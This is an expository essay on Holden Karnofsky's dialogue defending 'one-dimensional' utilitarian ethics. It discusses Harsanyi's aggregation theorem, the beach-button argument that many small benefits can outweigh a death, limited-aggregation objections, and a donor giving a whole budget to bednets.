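# Karnofsky's Defense of One-Dimensional Ethics

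## Harsanyi's 1955 theorem and the aim of future-proof ethics

*Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* is an essay in moral philosophy that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in February 2022. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2014. He took leave from the foundation in March 2023 to work on AI safety, according to the host of an interview on Podchaser, and is now at the AI company Anthropic. By "one-dimensional" he means an ethics in which the chance to help a very large number of people in the same way determines the decision. He argues that a modest benefit, given to enough people, can outweigh every other ethical consideration, and that a donor with $1 billion might be right to spend all of it on a single kind of health program.

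Karnofsky wrote his defense of one-dimensional ethics as a dialogue between two versions of himself, Utilitarian Holden and Non-Utilitarian Holden. He describes himself as "genuinely conflicted" and wrote the dialogue mainly to show how the utilitarian side answers basic objections, so Utilitarian Holden's lines are not necessarily Karnofsky's own opinions. Utilitarian Holden opens with the large premise that anyone who wants an ethics based on the needs and wants of others can derive utilitarianism (roughly, the view that one should always seek the greatest good for the greatest number) from a few simple assumptions. Karnofsky gives the derivation in two earlier pieces, both posted on 2 February 2022.

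### Future-proof ethics

The first piece, *Future-proof ethics* (2022), starts from the poor record of moral common sense. Societies that trusted their intuitions and customs endorsed slavery, lynching and the hanging of homosexuals, and people who rely on intuition and custom today risk making similar mistakes. Karnofsky wants to make decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress than the ones his peers' intuitions recommend. That progress may happen in society or in one person who has thought and learned more.

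The most credible candidate for a future-proof ethics that Karnofsky knows of rests on three pillars. The first is systemization, which means deriving moral judgments from a few deeply held principles instead of judging each case by intuition. He argues that convenience, fashion and disgust distort many intuitions, but that a person who relies on only a few can examine them closely and keep the ones least likely to be products of their time. He compares this to physics, where intuition is good enough to predict how a vase will fall off a desk, but unfamiliar cases call for the law of gravitation.

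The second pillar, thin utilitarianism, is a minimal version of utilitarianism with two commitments. The first is that any two benefits or harms can be compared using consistent weights, so saving one child from drowning must be worth some definite multiple of educating another. The second is that enough minor benefits can outweigh any harm. Thin utilitarianism doesn't include hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, or the maxim that the ends justify the means. The third pillar, sentientism, holds that anyone or anything capable of pleasure and suffering counts morally, whether a human, a farm animal or an AI system.

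Many readers found the aim circular. People today approve of recent moral change because it led to their own views, while a devout Christian of several centuries ago would see the same history as decline. Even random drift in norms would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that a choice is "future-proof" if it would still look good after ethics had improved, whatever improvement turns out to be, rather than merely changed. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what a more reflective and better-informed version of himself would think of him. He concedes that the series will not be relevant to anyone who regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as just another random change.

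This definition of "future-proof" answers the charge that Karnofsky defers to later views merely because they are later. But it gives no reason to expect that improvement leads toward utilitarianism, since a Catholic or a Kantian could adopt the same definition and expect improvement to lead somewhere else. As historical evidence, Karnofsky cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who died in 1832. Bentham called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts well before most people agreed. Karnofsky grants, however, that this track record is "far from a slam dunk". His case for utilitarianism therefore depends mostly on the second piece and the theorem at its center.

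### Four assumptions and a weighted sum

Utilitarians before the economist John Harsanyi wanted to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being but took the summing for granted. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits him with the first compelling arguments for it. This section concerns one of them, the aggregation theorem from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

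Karnofsky presents it for lay readers in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. An other-centered ethics, in his sense, is one based as far as possible on the needs and wants of others and not on the agent's own preferences and goals. It rules out favoring people in San Francisco because one lives there. It also rules out treating help for 1,000,000 people and for 1,000,010 as the same because the numbers feel the same, and giving in order to cultivate a self-image or pay off imagined debts. Someone with that aim, he thinks, should find four assumptions appealing:

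1. A particular set of persons matters ethically, and the goal of ethics is to benefit them. ("Persons" can include animals or computer programs.)
2. For each of these persons, it makes sense to call some states of the world better for them than others.
3. Expected utility is the right model both of what is better for each person and of what is ethically better overall.
4. If one option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, ethics should prefer it. This is the Pareto principle, which the dialogue calls the "win-win" principle.

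To find the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies how good each outcome is by its probability and adds up the results. The expected-utility model implies that any two benefits stand in a definite ratio. If a nice meal is exactly as good for someone as a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a long-lost relative, then finding the relative is 10,000 times as good as the meal. Karnofsky admits that real people do not behave this way, but he defends the model as an ideal because an agent who departs from it can accept, one by one, a series of gambles that together guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book").

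From the four assumptions it follows that ethics should maximize the expected value of

X = W₁·U₁ + W₂·U₂ + … + W_N·U_N

where U₁ is how good the state of the world is for person 1, W₁ is the ethical weight of person 1, and so on for all N persons.

### The four-person example

Karnofsky illustrates the logic with four people, A, B, C and D, who care only about how much money they have and value every dollar equally. Action 1 gives each of them $2,000. Action 2 gives A, B and C $1,000 each and D $6,000. Action 1 looks better at first because it is more equal. He then adds Action 1.5, a draw in which one person chosen at random gets $6,000 and the others get $1,000 each.

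Under assumption 1, these four are the only people who count. Assumption 2, together with the stipulation about money, determines what is good for them. By assumption 3, the draw is worth 0.75 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $6,000 = $2,250 to each person, compared with a certain $2,000 from equal shares. The draw is better for all four, so by assumption 4 it is ethically better than equal shares.

The step from the draw to Action 2 applies assumption 3 again, this time to the moral ranking. The draw is a lottery over four outcomes, one for each possible winner, and the best of them must be at least as good as the lottery. So at least one of these unequal outcomes is better than equal shares. To show that the outcome where D wins is better, the argument needs a premise that is not on the list: that the four people count equally. Without it, the answer depends on the weights. Moving from Action 1 to Action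 2 costs three people $1,000 each and gains D $4,000, which is an improvement only if D's weight is more than a quarter of the other three weights combined.

The stipulation about money matters just as much. Karnofsky thinks real people value wealth on something closer to a logarithmic scale, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth about as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. On that scale the draw is worth only as much as a guaranteed $1,565, and all four would choose equal shares. The prize would have to be closer to $20,000 for them to prefer the draw, and then only narrowly. So the theorem is not an argument against redistributing wealth, which Karnofsky favors. A utilitarian can value equality of money, or of anything else that affects how people's lives go, but cannot value equality of utility itself.

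### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The proof compares two coin flips. On the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both a coconut. On the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. On either flip, each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like, so by the Pareto principle the two flips are equally good.

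If coconuts for both have a value of zero, the first flip is worth half the value of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The two flips are equally good, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the two separate values. When only Ann's fruit changes, the Pareto principle also implies that moral value rises and falls in proportion to Ann's utility, and the constant of proportion is Ann's weight.

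The addition therefore comes from the arithmetic of probability, and the Pareto principle connects it to individual lives. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this assumption harmless because ethical theory can cover merely possible cases.

### What the theorem leaves open

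The theorem does not supply the weights. A utility scale has no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's numbers changes nothing about what is better for that person, but it can change which situation has the higher total. In Karnofsky's example, A has 10 and B has 20 in the first situation, for a total of 30, while A has 25 and B has 10 in the second, for a total of 35. Multiplying B's numbers by ten is equally legitimate, and it gives the first situation the higher total, 210 to 125.

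One way to get a common unit is hedonism, if pleasure and pain come in standard quantities. Another is the veil of ignorance, which Harsanyi introduced in 1953 and the philosopher John Rawls later made famous. Someone behind the veil knows everything about a society except which member they will be, and has an equal chance of being each. A self-interested chooser who maximizes expected utility would then maximize the average of everyone's utilities, which for a fixed population is the same as maximizing the sum. Rawls disagreed and held that the chooser would give priority to the worst off.

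Karnofsky treats the veil as shorthand for the whole theorem. In the money example, all four people choose Action 2 behind the veil because none of them knows who will get the $6,000. He is less sure that the veil solves the problem of units, because it is unclear whether it is coherent to speak of a chance of being somebody else, and especially unclear what chance one should assign to being a chicken. He prefers to admit that the weights have no principled basis and pick ones that seem fair. He thinks almost any "ballpark reasonable" set leads to the same controversial conclusions. The theorem itself lets an agent count their own interests a million times over, and only the other-centered motive rules this out.

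The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nothing guarantees the theorem's utility numbers measure well-being, since they come from how good gambles are for people. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a higher utility total (about 4.5) than one with ten and one with none (about 3.2), although well-being sums to ten in both cases. Ranking outcomes by total utility would then be prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to the worse off, rather than utilitarianism. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In her view, the word "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is about words. Karnofsky's argument does not depend on her being right, because under prioritarianism too, if a million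 people start out equally well off and receive the same benefit, the total gain is a million times the gain to one of them.

A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of persons, while many choices affect who will exist. Counting only people alive now makes it fine to create a large number of miserable people as long as the living benefit, while counting everyone who could ever exist implies that creating happy people benefits them. Karnofsky knows of no satisfying answer. He also notes that the mathematics probably stops working if the set is infinite.

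He is therefore uneasy about the assumptions that sound most innocent. Expected utility, the hardest of them to grasp, is among those he is most inclined to keep. His anti-utilitarian side sees the first and the fourth as the weakest links. His case against the fourth concerns a promise that A made to B:

| Situation | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A breaks the promise | 50 | 10 |
| A keeps the promise | 10 | 20 |
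| A gets an object they found | 49.9 | 10 |
| B gets the object they found | 10.1 | 20 |

Someone who thinks A should get the object must also think A should break the promise. Breaking it is slightly better for A than getting the object and no worse for B, while keeping it is slightly worse for A than letting B have the object and no better for B. Under the Pareto principle, all that matters here is who ends up with what. Many utilitarians accept the result and add that broken promises do further damage in real life. Karnofsky finds that reply neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. He is far more confident that breaking a promise is unethical than that it tends to have bad consequences.

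The principle also doesn't account for some kinds of fairness. A commenter on Karnofsky's post compared two gambles for Alice and Bob. In the first, a coin flip determines which of them gets a benefit. In the second, it determines whether both get it or neither does. Each person has the same chance of benefiting in both gambles, so the theorem ranks the gambles equally, but an egalitarian might prefer the second because it never benefits only one of them.

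### Utility legions and the limits of thin utilitarianism

The weighted sum is controversial because benefits to enough persons can outweigh any harm. Suppose N persons each have weight W, and a benefit raises each one's utility by u. The sum rises by N·W·u, which outweighs a harm that lowers the sum by H once N exceeds H ÷ (W·u). Cutting the weight to a hundredth, as someone might for chickens, only makes the required number a hundred times larger.

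Karnofsky uses the term "utility legion" for a group that is large enough, and can be helped simply enough, to outweigh everything else in this way. He coined it by analogy with the philosopher Robert Nozick's hypothetical "utility monster", a single being who gains so much from other people's losses that utilitarianism would sacrifice everyone else to it. His examples are the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, the billions of animals on American factory farms and, most numerous, the people of the future. These groups can seldom give anything back, which is part of why an ethics built around them feels so strange.

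Most people accept the first step, that preventing one case of malaria is worth, say, $5. But they reject multiplying that value, and deny that preventing a million cases could be worth more than everything they own. Under the four assumptions, these positions are inconsistent. Utilitarian Holden reaches the same result without the formula, using an argument about buttons and days at the beach.

One way to resist this conclusion is to rank some goods above any quantity of others, so that no number of beach days adds up to a life. But this means giving up the part of expected utility theory that lets a small enough chance of a great harm balance a minor benefit. A commenter also pointed out that Karnofsky's proof that monsters and legions must be possible needs premises beyond Harsanyi's, such as that utility has no upper limit. The argument for legions has a related gap, because the theorem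 sets weights for a fixed population and does not by itself rule out lower weights for a larger one. Karnofsky appeals to good faith in reply, arguing that once a person matters at all, there is a limit to how little they can count. That seems fair, but it comes from the other-centered motive and not from the proof.

Karnofsky applies thin utilitarianism only to acts that are good but usually considered optional, such as donating, volunteering or choosing a career in order to help others. He has a lot of sympathy, "though not total sympathy", for treating personal morality, government policy and large-scale giving differently. On this view, personal morality includes duties, such as keeping promises, that a person might honor even if they failed a utilitarian test. Government policy has to be consistent, fair and predictable. Large-scale giving has few norms of its own, so as long as it is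 legal and involves no coercion or deception, there is often little left to consider except who benefits and by how much.

The restriction avoids the cases where the Pareto principle looks worst, since choosing between two charities seldom means breaking a promise. It is a weaker answer to donors who believe they owe something to their own city, or to the victims of an injustice they have profited from. These donors would dispute that their giving is optional. Karnofsky writes in a footnote to his statement of thin utilitarianism that it does not describe his personal views. It has "significant pull" for him, but he also has significant reservations about it.

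## Why many small benefits could outweigh a death

In the first half of *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Utilitarian Holden argues that enough pleasant days at the beach are worth more than a human life. He offers four buttons to his opponent, who may press only one. Karnofsky deliberately leaves out questions about fairness and about how anyone came to face this choice.

| Button | Result |
|---|---|
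| 1 | Person 1 gets a relaxing day at the beach |
| 1A | There is a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people like Person 1 each get a day at the beach |
| 2 | Person 2 gets a few hours at the beach |
| 3 | Person 2 avoids a 1-in-100-million risk of dying in the prime of life |

### The argument in seven steps

1. Button 1 is better than Button 2, because a day at the beach is a bigger benefit than a few hours and it makes no difference which person gets it (impartiality).
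2. Button 2 is better for Person 2 than Button 3, because a few hours at the beach are worth a 1-in-100-million risk of death (expected utility, applied to one person's life).
3. Button 2 is therefore ethically better than Button 3, since it is better for Person 2 and no different for Person 1 (the win-win principle).
4. Button 1 is therefore better than Button 3 (transitivity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z).
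5. Button 1A is exactly as good as Button 1 (impartiality and the win-win principle together).
6. Button 1A is therefore better than Button 3.
7. Buttons 1A and 3 each offer a 1-in-100-million chance of something good. Cancelling the probability on both sides leaves the conclusion that 100 million days at the beach are better than preventing one death (expected utility, applied to the ethical ranking).

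Karnofsky names only the win-win principle in the dialogue. The other labels are the usual names for what the steps assume.

Non-Utilitarian Holden resists at step 2. His first instinct is to press Button 3, because a tragedy matters more than a trip to the beach. Utilitarian Holden answers that driving 230 to 250 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, so driving 2.3 to 2.5 miles carries a chance of about 1 in 100 million, and nearly everyone who enjoys the beach will drive farther than that to get there. Non-Utilitarian Holden wonders whether drivers are irrational. Utilitarian Holden replies that by that standard, people should basically never leave the house.

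The figure of 100 million is only the inverse of the risk. Someone who would drive 24 miles for the same few hours at the beach accepts a risk of about 1 in 10 million, so by that person's preferences, 10 million beach days would be enough to outweigh a death. A worse fate or a smaller pleasure makes the number larger. Utilitarian Holden thinks some number exists for any fate, even death by torture, because people could do more to avoid being kidnapped and tortured but are right not to bother.

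The multiplication happens at step 5, which Non-Utilitarian Holden calls "a little convoluted" but lets pass. By impartiality, giving a beach day to Person 1 is as good as giving it to someone drawn at random from 100 million similar people. The random draw and Button 1A each give every one of those people a 1-in-100-million chance of a beach day. If Button 1A's chance were even slightly higher, it would be better than the draw for all of them, and if it were lower, it would be worse for all of them, so by the win-win principle the two must be equally good. Anyone who dislikes risk may object to this step, since Button 1A will almost certainly help nobody.

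Karnofsky's general version of the argument, in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, allows different individuals to have different weights. It starts from any small sacrifice that is worth one person making for another being, such as giving up three cents to spare a chicken from a battery cage. If a 1-in-K chance of some disaster is less bad for that person than losing three cents, then sparing K chickens outweighs the disaster.

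### Headaches and speed limits

The philosopher Alastair Norcross had already defended this kind of trade in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He argued for a claim he called "life for headaches": there is some finite number of mild headaches that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent. Enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up through mutilation to death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

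This argument needs an unbroken, finite chain. Misfortunes could get worse at every link and still never reach death, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 rises forever without reaching 1. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) avoids this problem with a second argument, based on risk. One person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. Five million people each running that risk is, in turn, better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

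Dougherty (2013) makes a similar argument in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. Most people think it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life, but not wrong to cure someone's headache in a way that exposes them to a tiny risk of death. Dougherty argues that these views are inconsistent, because anyone who keeps curing headaches this way will probably cause a death.

Norcross also argued that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. He considered and rejected eight possible differences between this case and letting one person die to prevent many headaches, including the victims' anonymity and their consent to the risks of road travel. He pointed out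 that many victims never consented, since some are children and others die from air pollution without going near a car. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) made the same argument with coal miners, some of whom will die horribly so that other people can have electricity. That example is weaker, because miners are adults who get paid for the risk.

Karnofsky's contribution is mostly in the premises. Norcross appeals to common intuitions about large groups at risk. Karnofsky starts with one person's view of one small risk and extends it to a large group through the win-win principle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which button is wrong for whom. He also replaces pains with pleasures, which makes the conclusion harder to accept, since many people who would let someone die to end a billion headaches would not do so for a billion trips to the beach.

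### Distorted intuitions, promises and supervillains

Non-Utilitarian Holden opens by objecting that ethics is a set of intuitions, many of them incompatible, with no master system. Utilitarian Holden agrees that the intuitions conflict, but he thinks many of them reflect peer pressure and convenience rather than what is right. He adds that there has been little chance to test his principle within conventional morality, because only recently could ordinary people in rich countries send money anywhere and help enormous numbers of strangers.

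This reply could also undermine his own premises. Step 2 relies on how people feel about short drives, and convenience surely affects that feeling. Utilitarian Holden himself says that drivers usually ignore the risk of death. His best defense is that the preference survives reflection, since Non-Utilitarian Holden admits, after thinking about the risk, that he would still drive three miles to the beach. An intuition that survives reflection is better evidence than one that doesn't, but defenders of promise-keeping can say that theirs survives it too.

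In Karnofsky's example of A's promise to B, equal weights favor breaking the promise by 60 to 30, and the win-win principle doesn't allow subtracting anything for the broken promise. Karnofsky writes that he would often keep a promise even if he were certain that breaking it would hurt nobody and might help someone slightly. He is sympathetic to some unorthodox decision theories that might explain why keeping one's word is still the better policy in such cases, but he finds them too undeveloped to rely on.

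In the button example, the chooser only declines to remove a small risk. Nobody lies, breaks a promise or attacks anyone. Utilitarian Holden's broader conclusion that "there's no wrong you can't justify if it truly helps enough persons" therefore requires a win-win principle that also covers betrayals, and Karnofsky isn't sure the principle holds for those.

Non-Utilitarian Holden says the argument sounds like something a superhero movie villain would say to explain that the ends justify the means. Utilitarian Holden answers that he opposes such thinking in practice, at least in complicated situations. He says lying tends to hurt people, sometimes by damaging the social order, and people need rules of thumb because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act. He treats the question of what makes an act right in principle as separate. Non-Utilitarian Holden finds this interesting but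 neither conclusive nor "super satisfying".

Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, can accept all seven steps as a ranking of outcomes and still refuse to kill anyone for the sake of beach days. Norcross grants this but doubts that it removes most of the discomfort. In one of his cases, Fred is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town and hurrying to catch a train when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he keeps going, he kills nobody and intends nobody's death, yet most people would be just as appalled.

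### Goods that no number can outweigh

A more direct way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that some goods outrank any quantity of others, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B. Philosophers call such rankings lexicographic or non-Archimedean. Karnofsky concedes in a note to his piece on Harsanyi that they are possible. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agreed that no argument decisively refutes them, but said they have enough weird consequences that he would rather accept the utilitarian conclusion.

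The buttons show one of those consequences. If preventing a death outranks any number of hours at the beach, then so does preventing any chance of a death, however small. Step 2 fails, and no one should drive to the beach. A defender could make the drive acceptable by treating very small probabilities as zero, but then the risk to each of 100 million people could be treated as zero even though one of them would die on average. Norcross objects to the ranking itself. He argues that if death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes, then one person's death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

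One could instead give up transitivity. Then one death could be better than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs better than ten billion headaches, even though the headaches are better than the death. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who must press one of three buttons, each causing one of these outcomes. Whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better. Norcross thinks that avoiding the conclusion that preventing enough headaches can justify a death is not a good enough reason to accept this result.

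Some critics reject such trade-offs for extreme suffering rather than for death. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, the next dialogue in his series, Karnofsky compared a world of 10¹⁸ flourishing people with one containing 10¹⁸ people suffering horribly and a larger number whose lives are mediocre but worth living. On the total view, the second world is better if it has enough of these mediocre lives. The animal advocate Matt Ball replied in *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022) that no number would be enough, because other people's decent lives cannot offset horrible suffering.

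A forum commenter made a similar claim about the buttons, and Karnofsky answered that it seemed to imply people shouldn't leave the house. The commenter accepted that for a pure egoist, but said everyone else should go out because other people will suffer far worse, in expectation, if nobody helps them. This position is consistent, since it weighs suffering only against other suffering. But it means that a person with nobody to help should never risk a drive just to enjoy the beach, and few people believe that about their own lives.

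### Limited aggregation and repeated risks

Many philosophers want to add up some harms but not others. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) asks whether there is any number of people one should save from paralysis instead of saving one person from death, and whether there is any such number for migraines. Many people answer yes to the first and no to the second. Views that support both answers are called limited or partial aggregation, and Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve are among their best-known defenders. On Voorhoeve's account, a smaller harm counts against a stranger's death only if the person facing it could reasonably put avoiding it ahead of the stranger's life. Someone might be justified in saving their own legs first, but not in avoiding a headache.

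Horton argues that these views fail once risk enters. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates the argument in three cases, with "a zillion" as the large number:

- Snapping your fingers would cure one headache, with a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing someone else. You should snap, just as you should drive to fetch someone an aspirin.
- Snapping your fingers would cure a zillion headaches and kill one person, chosen at random from another zillion. According to limited aggregation, you must not.
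- You walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each one cures one headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets, and at the end the holder of the winning ticket dies.

Each button in the corridor seems exactly like the first case, so pressing it is permissible. But pressing them all has the same result as the second case, which limited aggregation forbids.

Wu defends limited aggregation. He first shows that the conflict doesn't depend on risk. Suppose a view says to save 40 arms rather than 2 lives, 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms, and 1 life rather than 3,200 fingers. Someone who follows it when facing these choices on three successive days saves 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, and gives up exactly twice as many of each. Horton used a similar reversal in a separate "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation, in which the groups that lose in separate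 choices win once all the losing groups are combined and weighed against all the winning groups. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma is fatal.

Wu's solution is to deny that a series of permissible choices must add up to a permissible result. He points out that ordinary morality already works this way. Nobody has to give up a zillionth of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar, but surely anyone who could give up a dollar so that a zillion strangers each gain one ought to do so. Wu argues that we can judge each choice separately or judge the whole plan, and that a problem arises only if we insist on both. Horton replies that judging each choice separately would mean that someone may not skip straight to the result those choices lead to. He also objects that judging the whole plan makes a rescuer's duty on Monday depend on whether the rescuer's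 weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu answers that each objection assumes the way of judging it is meant to support.

Even if Wu is right, Wu's point doesn't answer Karnofsky, because the button argument contains only one choice. A defender of limited aggregation has to reject the argument at a different point, most naturally at step 5. Button 1 gives Person 1 a guaranteed day at the beach, which can compete with a tiny risk to Person 2. Button 1A gives each of 100 million people only a tiny chance of a day at the beach, and none of those chances comes close to Person 2's stake. So the defender can prefer Button 1 to Button 3 and Button 3 to Button 1A.

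The drawback is that identity starts to matter. A beach day beats Button 3 if it goes to a known person, but not if it goes to someone drawn at random from 100 million people. Norcross's discussion of anonymous victims makes this distinction look arbitrary. A governor who kills the last survivors of a disaster in New York does equal wrong whether he lists their names and shoots them or bombs the city without learning who they were.

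Some defenders look at how people actually fare rather than at their prospects. *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher Emma Curran's work on aggregation and catastrophic risk, illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. All five would save Bernard, who will otherwise die. Alternatively, one dose each would vaccinate five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise get the disease. Judged by prospects, Bernard's near-certain death outweighs a one-in-five risk, but judged by results, each option leaves one person to the disease. Judging by results also favors Button 3 over Button 1A, because in the rare case where either button makes a difference, one person's death is weighed against beach days. This approach avoids favoring a beneficiary merely because we know who they are, but it gives up an idea central to Karnofsky's argument, that ethics should follow what is better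 for each person before anyone knows how things will turn out. Horton (2021), in the survey *Partial aggregation in ethics*, finds serious difficulties both for views that rank outcomes this way and for views that only say which acts are permissible. Curran (2025) has extended the debate to a philanthropist's choice about catastrophic risk.

### Who experiences the total?

One objection to adding up benefits across people is that when 100 million people each enjoy a day at the beach, nobody enjoys 100 million days. John Taurek argued similarly in the 1970s that different people's pains do not add up to a larger pain that anyone feels. Ball says that the universe doesn't suffer, and calls total happiness a "fictitious variable". A commenter on Karnofsky's series gave the example of three equally miserable roosters, two living in separate forests on one planet and the third living alone on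 another. The commenter asked where on the first planet there could be twice as much badness, since all of it exists in one rooster's mind or the other's.

The button argument doesn't depend on anyone experiencing a total, because each step concerns what is better for some individual, and the number 100 million comes from the odds each individual faces. The win-win principle also addresses part of the rooster case. Rescuing Leghorn without affecting Foghorn would be better for Leghorn and worse for nobody, so two miserable roosters are worse than one miserable rooster and one contented one.

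Christine Korsgaard's version of the objection applies to an earlier step. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than Jill does, she argues, giving it to him is better for Jack and worse for Jill, and there is no further fact about whether it is better on the whole. Someone who agrees with her can reject step 1 on the grounds that Button 1 is better for Person 1, Button 2 is better for Person 2, and neither is better overall. When a Kantian commenter made this argument, Karnofsky asked whether it meant that acting on climate change, even if it made people today somewhat worse off, was neither good nor bad overall. The commenter answered that people have duties to future generations, whoever they turn out to be, and that moral judgments apply to actions rather than whole states of the world. But someone who rejects step 1 on these grounds can't say that a full day at the beach for one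 stranger is better than a few hours for another.

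## Why a whole budget could go to one cause

In the second half of *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Utilitarian Holden imagines a donor with $1 billion to split between two programs. Every $2,000 spent on bednets averts one child's death from malaria. Every $15,000 spent on schools in disadvantaged parts of the United States gives one pupil a much better education from kindergarten through high school, worth about $10,000 a year in extra earnings. The whole sum could avert 500,000 deaths or improve the education of about 67,000 pupils. Utilitarian Holden would spend all of it on bednets as long as they are available at that price.

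The figures are hypothetical, though Karnofsky considers them roughly realistic. He ignores what the surviving children or the pupils might later do for others. He calls it plausible, but "probably not strictly true", that the donor should fund basic global health programs before anything else that helps humans in the near term.

This example is easier to accept than the one about beach days, because the larger benefit also goes to more people. Most people would rather avoid a 10% chance of an early death than get a 10% chance of a better education, so people behind the veil of ignorance would choose bednets. At these prices, schools would be the better choice only if a better education were worth more than 7.5 times as much as a child's life. Even someone who refuses to add up small benefits can accept choosing bednets here. It is harder to decide whether bednets should get the whole budget,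 down to the last dollar.

### Diminishing returns

Non-Utilitarian Holden points out that he wouldn't put all his savings into one stock, or spend all his money on bananas because they are the best value. Utilitarian Holden agrees, but says the reason is diminishing returns. The hundredth banana of the week is worth much less than the first, and losing half of one's savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. In his example, the returns on bednets don't diminish, because they still avert a death for every $2,000 at the end of the billion-dollar budget.

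A donor can use a common scale for benefits to decide when to switch causes, so the scale doesn't by itself imply that one cause should get everything. Suppose a better education is worth a fifth of a life, and $75,000 spent on schools therefore does as much good as averting one death. The donor should then switch to schools once bednets cost more than $75,000 per death averted. Spending everything on bednets makes sense only if the price stays below that level, so the donor's budget has to be small compared with the need. Utilitarian Holden grants that it would be bad if everyone gave to the same charity, but he thinks diversification applies to the world's giving as a whole. If the world spends $10 billion too little on global health, a donor with $1 billion can reasonably spend all of it there.

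A recent grant gives some idea of how quickly returns fall. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026), as Karnofsky's former foundation Open Philanthropy is now called, announced a $276 million grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. GiveWell estimates that the nets will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. That is twice Karnofsky's price, but a better education would still have to be worth more than 3.6 lives to compete. The grant will supply nearly every household at least once between 2027 and 2029, in a country with about 11% of the world's malaria deaths. A donor trying to spend $1 billion on nets would probably have to pay more per death averted before the money ran out.

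GiveWell funds many kinds of health program and tries to support everything above a cost-effectiveness threshold. According to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell lowered that threshold this year from 8 times its benchmark to 6 because it expected more money. The least effective grant it will make can now do a quarter less good per dollar than before. A drop of that size wouldn't make schools the better choice in Karnofsky's example, but it can easily change the ranking of health programs that are close in value. His claim about global health as a category is therefore easier to defend than his suggestion that a single health intervention might deserve the whole billion.

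### Debts and injustice close to home

Non-Utilitarian Holden also feels he owes something because he has benefited from an unequal society, where some children grow up in safe, wealthy neighborhoods and go to excellent schools while others don't. He suggests that if he had $1 billion, he should spend some of it on making things fairer.

Utilitarian Holden replies that bednets are good value partly because other donors have neglected them. Money can fix a shortage of nets more easily than it can fix a bad school, and the donor might do more good for schools by working in education directly. Other people are also working on education, so it won't be ignored. But his main argument is that the beneficiaries wouldn't choose to split the money, so the split must come from the donor's guilt or wish to show that he cares. He also suspects scope neglect, the tendency to feel little difference between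 large amounts. Giving $100 million to each of ten causes may feel ten times as good as giving $1 billion to one, because $100 million and $1 billion feel much the same.

Scope neglect may explain why ten gifts feel better than one, but it doesn't answer the point about debts. Non-Utilitarian Holden may concede too much when he says his debts are about him rather than about other people's preferences. Repaying a loan isn't self-indulgent, because the lender is entitled to the money. If the donor's wealth came partly from a system that harmed pupils in poor schools, those pupils may have a claim on it. The veil of ignorance leaves such claims out, because the people behind it consider only how much each person might gain.

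Utilitarian Holden could reply that the donor should pay any debts first and that his argument covers the rest. That is reasonable, but then the amount available for bednets depends on how much the donor owes. The debts might not all be local either. On a broad view of unfair privilege, the donor probably also owes something to poor people abroad, who are much worse off.

### Is it selfish to avoid risk?

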